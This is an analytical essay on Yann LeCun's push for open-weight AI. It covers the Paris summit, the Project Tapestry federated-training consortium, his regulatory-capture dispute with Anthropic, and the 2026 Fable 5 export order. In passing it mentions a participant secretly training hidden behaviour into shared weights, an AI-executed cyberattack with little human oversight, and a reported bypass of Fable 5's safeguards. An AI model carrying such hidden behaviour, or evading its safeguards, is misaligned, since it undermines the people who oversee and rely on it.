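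Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though their models were small. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens. That took 6 × 10²² floating-point operations by the European Commission's approximation, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took more than 600 times as many. When LeCun spoke to the Council, the method worked, but nobody had publicly shown that independent organisations could use it to train a model as good as the best.

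Those two projects also divided up public text, which every site could have downloaded. LeCun wants sites to train on archives that the others never see. This makes the collaboration more worthwhile, because each site adds something new, but it also makes the copies diverge more and the data harder to check.

### DeepSeek and the Paris science days

The Paris summit came seven weeks after LeCun's briefing. Researchers met first, on 6 and 7 February 2025, at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. HEC Paris reported that Michael Jordan, a Berkeley computer scientist and statistician, opened their conference by calling the race to build the biggest language model "not feasible". LeCun had long thought language models were the wrong design. In Paris he again argued for open foundation models and said outlawing them would be a "huge mistake".

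The Chinese company DeepSeek had given him a new example in January by publishing the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step and did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DW reported that the release led to a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price. Many commentators took R1 as a sign that China was overtaking the United States, but LeCun said it showed open models overtaking proprietary ones. His reason was that DeepSeek had built on published work, including Meta's, and had published its own work for others to use.

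LeCun was right that openness had helped DeepSeek, but he exaggerated when he said open models were overtaking closed ones. They have stayed some months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek was also a poor example of the shared open model he had described in New York, because a single company had trained R1 in one country and had not released its training data.

### What the declaration promised on openness

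Fifty-eight states, including France, China, India and Canada, signed the summit's declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They said their actions rested on three principles, including "solutions - focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

This was progress for LeCun's side, because the Bletchley Declaration had not dealt with open release. But the phrase about countries' frameworks lets each government keep its existing rules on open models and add new ones, so the signatories promised nothing like the unified, permissive regulation that LeCun had requested. They also left "open" undefined. Elsewhere they called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which gives no guidance on a model that is open but unsafe. Their promise to avoid market concentration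 came closest to addressing LeCun's main concern.

This loose wording suited governments with different aims. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would "embrace the power of open source", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), China argued that open-source AI would benefit everyone, while critics saw it as a way to spread Beijing's influence.

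The signatories did not propose a universal model. Their closest proposal was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support existing projects and make them less fragmented. It was meant to help with data, computing power, finance and model development, all of which a shared model would need.

### The British and American refusals

Neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration, and neither is known to have objected to its passage on open models. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more attention to national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated these reasons to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the text the government disagreed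 with. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no reasons for refusing, but thought the two countries had opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance's speech supports that reading. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also said that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). LeCun had been making this argument since 2023. Vance also complained that some companies avoided the costs of European privacy law by blocking European users, which Meta had partly done with its newer Llama licences.

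Vance used "open" in a different sense from LeCun. He praised an "open regulatory environment" and a "spirit of openness and collaboration", by which he meant few rules and willing foreign partners. He wanted American AI to be the "gold standard" worldwide and the United States to be other countries' "partner of choice", whereas LeCun wanted those countries not to need such a partner.

Vance also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". DW mentioned DeepSeek's free release alongside this remark. The warning is reasonable for a telephone network or a chatbot running on Chinese servers, but much less convincing for downloaded weights, which DeepSeek does not control. DeepSeek may still have trained the model to avoid certain subjects or hide a fault.

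### Public-interest money

The summit also produced funding. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million from the French government, Google, Salesforce, several foundations and others. The money was for datasets, open-source tools and ways of auditing AI. Nine countries joined as partners, including Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, and the heads of Mistral, Hugging Face and Kyutai supported it. Google, which keeps its most capable models closed, was a core partner, while Meta was not listed.

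The partnership hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. That could pay for many of the local datasets LeCun wanted, but it would not go far towards a model that competes with the best. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its successor costs as much again.

### Criticism of the summit on safety

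Bengio presented the first full *International AI Safety Report* at the summit. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley Park, but the Paris declaration does not mention it. The signatories commended the earlier summits and "noted" their voluntary commitments. They promised to keep addressing only one kind of risk, that to "information integrity", which chiefly means disinformation. LeCun had told the UN Security Council in December that predictions of a flood of AI disinformation were "clearly" overblown. The declaration does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or losing control of AI systems.

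Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency. The Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, were disappointed because they wanted a shared direction for regulation, but they welcomed the move away from "AI safety" as the organising idea.

Amodei had the better complaint. A declaration can reasonably cover jobs and energy as well as catastrophe, but governments had a scientific report on the dangers and did not respond to it. The omission was convenient for companies that publish weights, but it did little for LeCun's larger plan, because a government asked to help train a universal model will want to know what happens if the model proves dangerous.

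### Project Tapestry

In the speech that Belshaw transcribed, LeCun said he tried to persuade Meta's leadership to take an important part in the shared model, but the idea "didn't quite fly". After leaving the company, he took the idea to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations that IBM and Meta had launched in 2023. The AI Alliance (2026) announced Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026, with LeCun as chief science adviser.

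The plan had developed around the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi that February. The United States endorsed the summit's final declaration and encouraged other countries to build "sovereign" AI with American chips, cloud services and models, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Tapestry's founders use "sovereign" differently, to mean that a country helps make the base model and owns the version it builds from it.

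LeCun still wants companies to publish weights, but he no longer treats publication as enough. "Most of the world downloads the result," he says in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026). "Almost no one shapes the process." In 2023, by contrast, he presented models like Llama as the answer to concentrated power.

About 30 researchers and officials worked on the design in Paris on 7 and 8 May. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a plan in which each participant receives the base model, trains it further on local data and returns the change in its weights. Reviewers decide what goes into the next version of the base model. A participant may also give its data to the whole consortium, or use some of it only in its own model. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, calls the aim "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should lose access because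 a company changes its strategy.

On 23 June LeCun presented the project at the UN's Open Source Week in New York. He said that most countries might lack the money, resources or talent to build their own language models, and that the models from those that could were good but not great. He argued that countries could surpass the proprietary systems by working together. He named participants from India, Vietnam, Japan, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries, as well as the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which stand to benefit from a plan under which every country runs its own data centre.

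LeCun's argument that a shared open model could surpass closed ones depends on data that closed companies cannot get, such as national archives and industrial records. Training on that data could well produce the best model for Vietnamese law or Kazakh literature, but it would help much less with programming. Since LeCun himself expects people to use whichever system is best, many will choose the model that is better at programming.

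He also told them that countries may already have lost the race to build language models, and that the next revolution, in AI that understands the physical world, was "up for grabs". His own company is betting on that kind of AI. So he was asking governments to pool resources for a kind of model he expects to lose its importance. He could answer that governments would learn to train models together, and that the same method might work for later designs.

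Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, was more cautious at the same event. He argued that openness needs to come with investment and training, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum, and proposed a global AI fund and a network of centres for sharing knowledge.

### What the first training runs found

The consortium finished its first two experiments on 1 September 2026. Participants included BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian project, and Monash University in Australia, and the work ran on four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The participants trained shared models by exchanging only weights, and each site's data stayed where it was. The AI Alliance argues that earlier projects had shown training across data centres, and that what was new was training between institutions with no common employer, legal system or hardware.

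The consortium acknowledged that merging the sites' weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. This is a problem for the whole approach, because training across distant sites is practical only if they can go a long time between exchanges. Later experiments may find a better way of merging, and DeepMind's results suggest that one exists for data that the sites have in common.

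Unequal computing power caused another problem. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from the Australian site. In a worldwide consortium, the countries with little computing power, which LeCun most wants to include, could contribute very little to the common model. However, a site that lost contact with its partner kept training from the last update it had received.

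The researchers' most important finding for LeCun's case was that further training on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A model could therefore give survey answers that reflect a Vietnamese family's respect for the elderly, and still give an American answer when someone asks what to do about an ageing parent. In June the AI Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, and the September finding is a reason to ask how it measured that progress.

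*Fluent but Culturally Distant* (2025) had already reported a similar problem in India. On four tasks about values and practices, models built for Indian languages matched Indian norms no better than global models, and all of them were worse guides to Indian values than an average American. Further training on regional data did not help and sometimes made models worse at recalling existing knowledge. The researchers blamed a shortage of good, untranslated cultural text at every stage of training.

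This evidence weakens LeCun's earlier claim that cheap fine-tuning of an American model would give the world a variety of assistants. It gives some support to Tapestry's plan to put local material into the base model from the start, but the consortium has not yet shown that this works better.

### Who pays and who decides

LeCun said in June that participants would provide the resources, and he asked governments to give their universities and companies an incentive to join. Those resources are enough for experiments, but a model that competes with the best would need thousands of chips for months. A participant that can afford that many chips may prefer to build its own model or buy access to someone else's. The workshop in May listed funding among the project's four main obstacles. Current AI attended and offered itself as a possible partner, but the workshop's report records no financial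 contribution.

LeCun hopes that costs will fall. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum, he suggested in New York that AI hardware might follow the same path as the fibre-optic cables laid during the dot-com boom, which became cheap after the crash. That may happen, but the companies that build closed models could buy the cheap hardware too.

The participants have also not settled who controls the model's behaviour. They plan to leave most of that to each country, which would train its own version to follow local laws and values. A government could then train its version to praise the ruling party. LeCun's argument for diversity gives no reason to exclude such a government, and nobody could exclude it once the base model is public.

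Somebody must also decide which updates enter the base model. The AI Alliance wants to follow the practice of open-source software, where maintainers review each contribution and can reverse it later. But reviewers cannot read weights as they would read code, so they would have to rely on tests to detect hidden behaviour that a participant had trained into the model. This would give the people who run the tests considerable power over the project, although it is intended to prevent anyone from having too much power.

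Assigning responsibility for harm is even harder. The EU AI Act would make somebody answerable for the model, and would add heavier duties for systemic risk if the model rivalled the best available. Yet Tapestry is supposed to have "no single authority over the run". The most practical solution would be for the Alliance's non-profit to accept the duties, and any fines, on everyone's behalf. It would then need the power to refuse a release, which some members would probably resent.

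### What can leak from private data

LeCun tells countries that they can contribute without handing over their data. This is true, but the data can still leak, because a change in weights depends on the text that produced it. If a site trained on a single sentence and sent the raw weight change, an expert could often reconstruct the sentence. Reconstruction becomes much harder after hundreds of steps on millions of documents. But language models memorise some passages word for word, and anyone who downloads the finished model can try to extract them by prompting it.

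Engineers have two main defences. With *secure aggregation*, encryption lets the coordinator see the sum of all the updates but not any single one. With *differential privacy*, each site limits how much any one document can affect its update and adds random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* assigns both methods, and the analysis of leaks, to a provisional working group, according to its technical site.

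Secure aggregation also conflicts with the plan for reviewing contributions. A reviewer has to see a country's update to approve or reverse it, but secure aggregation is designed to hide individual updates. The consortium will probably have to choose between privacy and scrutiny for each kind of data. Public archives of folk songs need little protection, while hospital records should perhaps stay out of the shared model.

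At the Paris workshop, Hector Liu of the K2 model project said that developers must be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data in case a government later wants one collection removed. The consortium could retrain the base model without that collection, but copies that people had already downloaded would still reflect the removed data.

### What exists at the end of 2026

By its September report, the consortium had working software for training across institutions, the results of two experiments and a growing list of partners, but it had not produced its own base model. According to the AI Alliance, the project will start from an existing open-weight model and switch to its own once it has enough computing power, data and experience. Until then, its members depend on a developer that chose to publish its weights, a dependence LeCun wants to end.

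The schedule on the project's main page is ambitious:

| Date | Planned work |
|---|---|
| September to November 2026 | Training with more than two participants, a second attempt at cultural alignment, and rules for managing data |
| End of 2026 | A small model trained from scratch, and the first national or industry versions |
| First half of 2027 | Larger training runs, and early use by governments and industry |
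| Summer 2027 or later | An attempt to match the best models, if there is enough money, data and computing power |

The project has neither the regional supercomputers nor the common rules on open models that LeCun asked the Security Council for. He has gone ahead with volunteers and machines that participants already own, which is a sensible way to start. But this leaves the project competing with companies that release a new model every few months. By the summer of 2027, it would have to match whatever has replaced Llama and today's leading Chinese open models.

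## Who gains from open and closed models

LeCun wants a shared model because he expects a few companies to control access to AI unless strong open models exist. He has accused the heads of three of those companies of lobbying for that outcome. His critics make a similar accusation against him, since Meta employed him and had commercial reasons to give its models away. A company's requests to governments and its release decisions are public evidence of its motives, though motives are hard to prove.

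### LeCun's charge and Hassabis's reply

On 29 October 2023, LeCun posted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying". According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he told those campaigning on doomsday risks that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, and that they too would consider this a catastrophe.

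LeCun argued that frightened governments would regulate research and development, and that open-source AI would not survive the rules. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then own the systems through which people get their information, which would damage democracy and cultural diversity. According to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, he said this kept him up at night. He added that anyone who wants to regulate AI research must think that AI researchers are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. This is a poor argument, because governments regulate drug trials without thinking any of this about chemists.

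Two days later, Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He said he worried about present harms such as deepfakes, about people misusing general-purpose systems, and about losing control of much more capable ones. He wanted governments to start work early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

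Hassabis rejected LeCun's account of his motives, but he also described misuse as partly a question of who has access to AI systems. A government that shared this concern might well limit open release, so his reply does little to ease LeCun's fear about the effect on open models.

### What the companies asked for

Altman had given LeCun some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models, though he also said new laws should not stop smaller companies and small-scale open-source projects from innovating. In Brussels, by contrast, OpenAI and Google mostly asked for fewer obligations. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed*, an Associated Press report in The Star, described technology leaders as calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that suited them.

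The best study of the question gives LeCun only limited support. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, mostly about the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

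Most of these experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that rules were keeping out new rivals. One said developers were not trying to protect a market because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. Another said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

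Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private. A company that wanted strict rules to shut out its rivals would have reason to push for them hardest in private, so this is fairly strong evidence against the charge as LeCun made it.

The study's sample was small, and the point about commercial products is out of date now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The point about billion-dollar training runs also leaves out the competitors LeCun had in mind. A start-up that builds on Llama doesn't pay for a training run, so a rule that stopped Meta from publishing the weights would remove its cheapest way to enter the market.

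The experts in the study also described companies making the same arguments as LeCun. Some asked governments to regulate individual uses instead of general-purpose models, and some opposed rules on open models by calling open source an engine of economic growth. One European interviewee cited attempts to widen the AI Act's open-source exemption as an example of industry weakening the law. Wei and colleagues list both LeCun and Altman among the people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

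### A rule's effect and its supporters' motives

Altman could gain from a licensing law and sincerely believe in it, and the law could be good or bad regardless. Sprinkler makers, for example, profit from a fire code that requires sprinklers, and the code may still save lives.

LeCun was right that licensing could hurt open models even if everyone who supported it was sincere. Suppose a licence required developers to watch for misuse and cut off anyone responsible. OpenAI could comply, but no developer could monitor or cut off people running copies of a model on their own computers. The requirement would therefore prohibit publishing the weights of any model that needed a licence, even if the law never mentioned open source.

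But under Wei and colleagues' definition, that would be capture only if the law also harmed the public. If the models could help someone start an epidemic, keeping their weights private would serve the public, even if OpenAI also profited. LeCun's charge therefore depends on his view that the danger is small, not just on whether OpenAI would benefit.

The EU did not adopt the kind of law he feared, either.

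### The dispute with Anthropic

By late 2025 LeCun was directing his accusations of regulatory capture mainly at Anthropic. That November the company reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using dubious studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. The attackers had used Claude, Anthropic's own closed model, so the report was embarrassing for the company and a weak argument against open models in particular.

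In June 2026, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). The industry's letter supporting open weights followed in July. Twenty-five companies signed at first, and OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

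Two of the three companies LeCun had accused in 2023 were thus asking Washington not to restrict open weights. They gave up little by signing, and Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, observed that they signed only after news coverage had focused on their absence. Even so, a company determined to outlaw open models would have been unlikely to sign. OpenAI had also published the weights of gpt-oss the year before.

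On 27 July, Amodei explained Anthropic's refusal. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposed the ban because criminals would ignore it, and he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He asked for three other measures, which affect Anthropic and its open competitors differently.

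| Measure Amodei supports | Likely effect on Anthropic | Likely effect on developers of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Weaker Chinese competitors | Chinese developers have less capable models to publish |
| Crack down on industrial-scale distillation | Competitors can no longer copy Claude cheaply | Chinese developers lose a cheap way to catch up; others lose little |
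| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Has to test its own models, but can add safeguards and monitor users if a test finds a danger | Have to test too, but may be unable to publish if the danger returns once users remove the safeguards |

All three measures would help Anthropic compete with open models, which it has strong reasons to want. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, points out that every business that adopts an open model is one fewer customer for Claude. None of the measures would stop people from downloading, running or altering a model that passed its tests, so Masnick goes too far in describing Anthropic's position as a ban on everything that makes open models good. Amodei also mentioned research, some of it Anthropic's own, on training methods that might make open models safer, which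 would help more of them pass.

LeCun renewed the attack on 22 November 2026. He was responding to a video of Amodei's testimony to the US Senate on 25 July 2023, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Amodei had testified that a model released in an uncontrolled way is "entirely out of your hands". LeCun wrote that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2" had been to exaggerate dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control. He also said that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good through evidence and reason, "basically owns Anthropic", and called the movement a messianic cult. Amodei had not replied publicly by 25 November, when Faisal's article appeared.

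The case of GPT-2 supports part of what LeCun says. Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI in February 2019, when the company withheld the full version of that language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Researchers at Cornell later had people rate the credibility of the model's writing out of ten. A version half the size, which OpenAI had released in August, scored 6.72 and the full version scored 6.91, a very small difference. The large volume of fake news expected from GPT-2 never appeared.

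But OpenAI itself published the full model that November. When it announced GPT-2, it was a non-profit with no AI product to sell, so the episode is better evidence of excessive caution than of a plan to control the market.

Events in June 2026 also count against LeCun's account of Amodei's motives. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, the company objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) but repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair, legally defined process. Repeating this while under such an order suggests that the company did not support these powers only to restrain others. According to Financial Times research in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published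 that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times the figure for OpenAI and Altman. Critics said these warnings had helped to bring on the order. If so, they hurt Anthropic's business, which makes a commercial motive less plausible.

Anthropic's arguments were less consistent. It complained that the ability that worried the government was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is the same argument about marginal risk that supporters of open weights make. Amodei could reply that he wants tests to settle such questions for every model, but Anthropic, like Meta, evidently finds the argument more persuasive when its own model is at stake.

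LeCun is right that Anthropic would profit from some of the rules it supports, and that mandatory tests could block the release of a very dangerous open model. The evidence does not support his claim that Amodei wants open models in general to be illegal.

### Why Meta gives models away

Meta earns its money from advertising on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see and to help businesses write those advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so publishing the weights of their best models would give away their main product. When Meta published Llama, it gave away something it used to run its business but did not sell.

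Meta can also benefit financially from releasing its models for free. If outside developers find a cheaper way to run Llama, Meta can copy it. For a company that spends 10 billion dollars a year on running models, a 10% improvement would save a billion. Free models also limit what rivals can charge for theirs. Cheap tools for making pictures and video help people make more posts for Instagram and help small businesses make more advertisements to place there.

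The Decoder suggested in 2023 that Meta might want Llama to become like Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away. Developers would build on Llama, and Meta could sell additional services. Llama's licence terms fit this idea, since Meta reserved the right to refuse its largest competitors a licence.

These benefits are greatest for a company that is behind. If Meta had the best model, publishing it would help competitors more than it helped Meta, and the company might prefer to keep users on its own assistant. A company that spends far more on training each model will also want more in return. Meta's reasons for supporting openness in 2023 might therefore not last, which is a problem for any government that treats a company's releases as a permanent public resource.

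Meta later seems to have decided case by case whether to release its models' weights. By June 2026, French Tech Journal was writing that the company had "clammed up". In August, Meta published the weights of a small model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In September, it released the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

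On 15 October 2026, Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model can run on Apple desktop computers. It was the most capable US open-weight model at the time, but Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it by December. LeCun had left Meta more than nine months before the release, so the company evidently still sees its own advantages in publishing some weights.

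### LeCun's years at Meta and his departure

LeCun supported open research long before Llama. He pushed Meta to open a laboratory in Paris in 2015, and researchers there created the first Llama, according to Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025). Meta's researchers also produced PyTorch, a free toolkit widely used to build neural networks.

At VivaTech, LeCun described how Meta decided to open Llama 2. He said its leaders debated the question every week, and that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for release. Eventually Zuckerberg agreed and asked them how to do it. This is LeCun's own recollection, three years later, and it reflects well on him. But The Decoder had guessed in 2023 that he might have started Meta's open-source strategy, and his earlier record makes the story believable.

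If LeCun pressed for the release, he was not simply repeating his employer's policy, and he had more to do with that policy than senators might have gathered from his testimony that he did not develop it. The testimony could still be accurate, since a person can argue for a decision without making it, but the senators would have wanted to know about his role in the release he was defending.

The Decoder argued that a scientist as respected as LeCun could choose his employer, so his statements probably reflected his own beliefs. This is persuasive, but his sincerity does not make his role harmless. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying people to change their minds. Meta gave LeCun a large laboratory and a prominent title, and in return it had a Turing Award winner who sincerely made the case it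 wanted governments to hear.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which develops models of the physical world. In December he said that Zuckerberg liked the project, but that its possible uses went beyond Meta's interests. Meta would be a partner. In Paris the following June, his explanation for leaving was more critical of Meta. He said its leaders had drawn his old research laboratory into short-term work on Llama, and that there had been talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. He insisted that he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg.

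After leaving Meta, LeCun continued to demand open models in 2026, including while Meta was keeping its stronger models closed. Someone who supported open models only for his salary would have had less reason to continue, so the simplest version of the charge, that he was a spokesman for Meta, fails.

The test is imperfect, though. According to Kitson, AMI Labs raised one billion euros in a single day and also follows an open-source approach. It does not sell language models, so it loses nothing when free ones take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun's investors also benefit if people believe his claim that those companies are working on the wrong technology. He might find it hard to change his mind in public after three years of fierce argument, whoever paid him. His consistency is good evidence that he believes what he says, but governments cannot use it to judge whether open weights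 are safe.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

LeCun predicted that a few companies would control AI if regulation destroyed open-source AI. Regulation did not destroy it, so nobody can say whether he was right. But events in 2026 show how much people depend on closed models and who can take them away.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as its most powerful public model. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It could not practically apply a nationality rule to a shared online service, so it switched both models off for everyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). According to several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed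 at particular AI models instead of chips.

Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day, DW reported. Fable's users had been without it for about 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

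This order is the best evidence for LeCun's warning about national dependence. A European hospital could have lost the model it relied on overnight, through no fault of its own, and then had to wait for American officials to decide whether the model suited American interests. No government could have cut off the hospital's access to weights it had already downloaded. The order was not quite an isolated case, since officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

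The episode fits less well with LeCun's account of who is to blame. He had predicted that companies would use regulation to gain control, but here a government took control from a company that objected. The damage was limited, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. LeCun condemned the order as a tool of power while it was in force, but he expected its overall effect to be small. If the flaw in Fable's safeguards had been serious, the ability to switch the model off would have been valuable.

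### Open models from a few countries

Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are becoming a "duopoly" and that open-weight models are the only counterweight for start-ups, universities and businesses. As an example of market power, they say Anthropic had reduced its best model's abilities when people used it to improve someone else's model. "Duopoly" leaves out Google, which Axios counts as one of Anthropic's two biggest closed rivals. But three companies are still very few, and their customers can switch to a free alternative that is only months behind.

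Most of that alternative comes from China. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated in October that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one without two new American models, Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam. He thought the two releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

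LeCun said in 2023 that without open models, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI. Open models survived, but the companies that build the most capable systems are still mostly in the United States and China. Publishing weights has spread access to AI much more widely than the ability to create it. With Project Tapestry, LeCun is trying to spread that ability too.

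Even access to a downloaded model is not fully secure, because people need chips to run it, and governments can restrict chips too. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China because access to them determines who can build powerful AI.

Downloaded weights also become outdated. To keep up, a country that downloaded Llama 3.1 in 2024 needs someone to keep publishing better models. Meta hesitated over doing so for much of 2026, and the Chinese companies could also stop.
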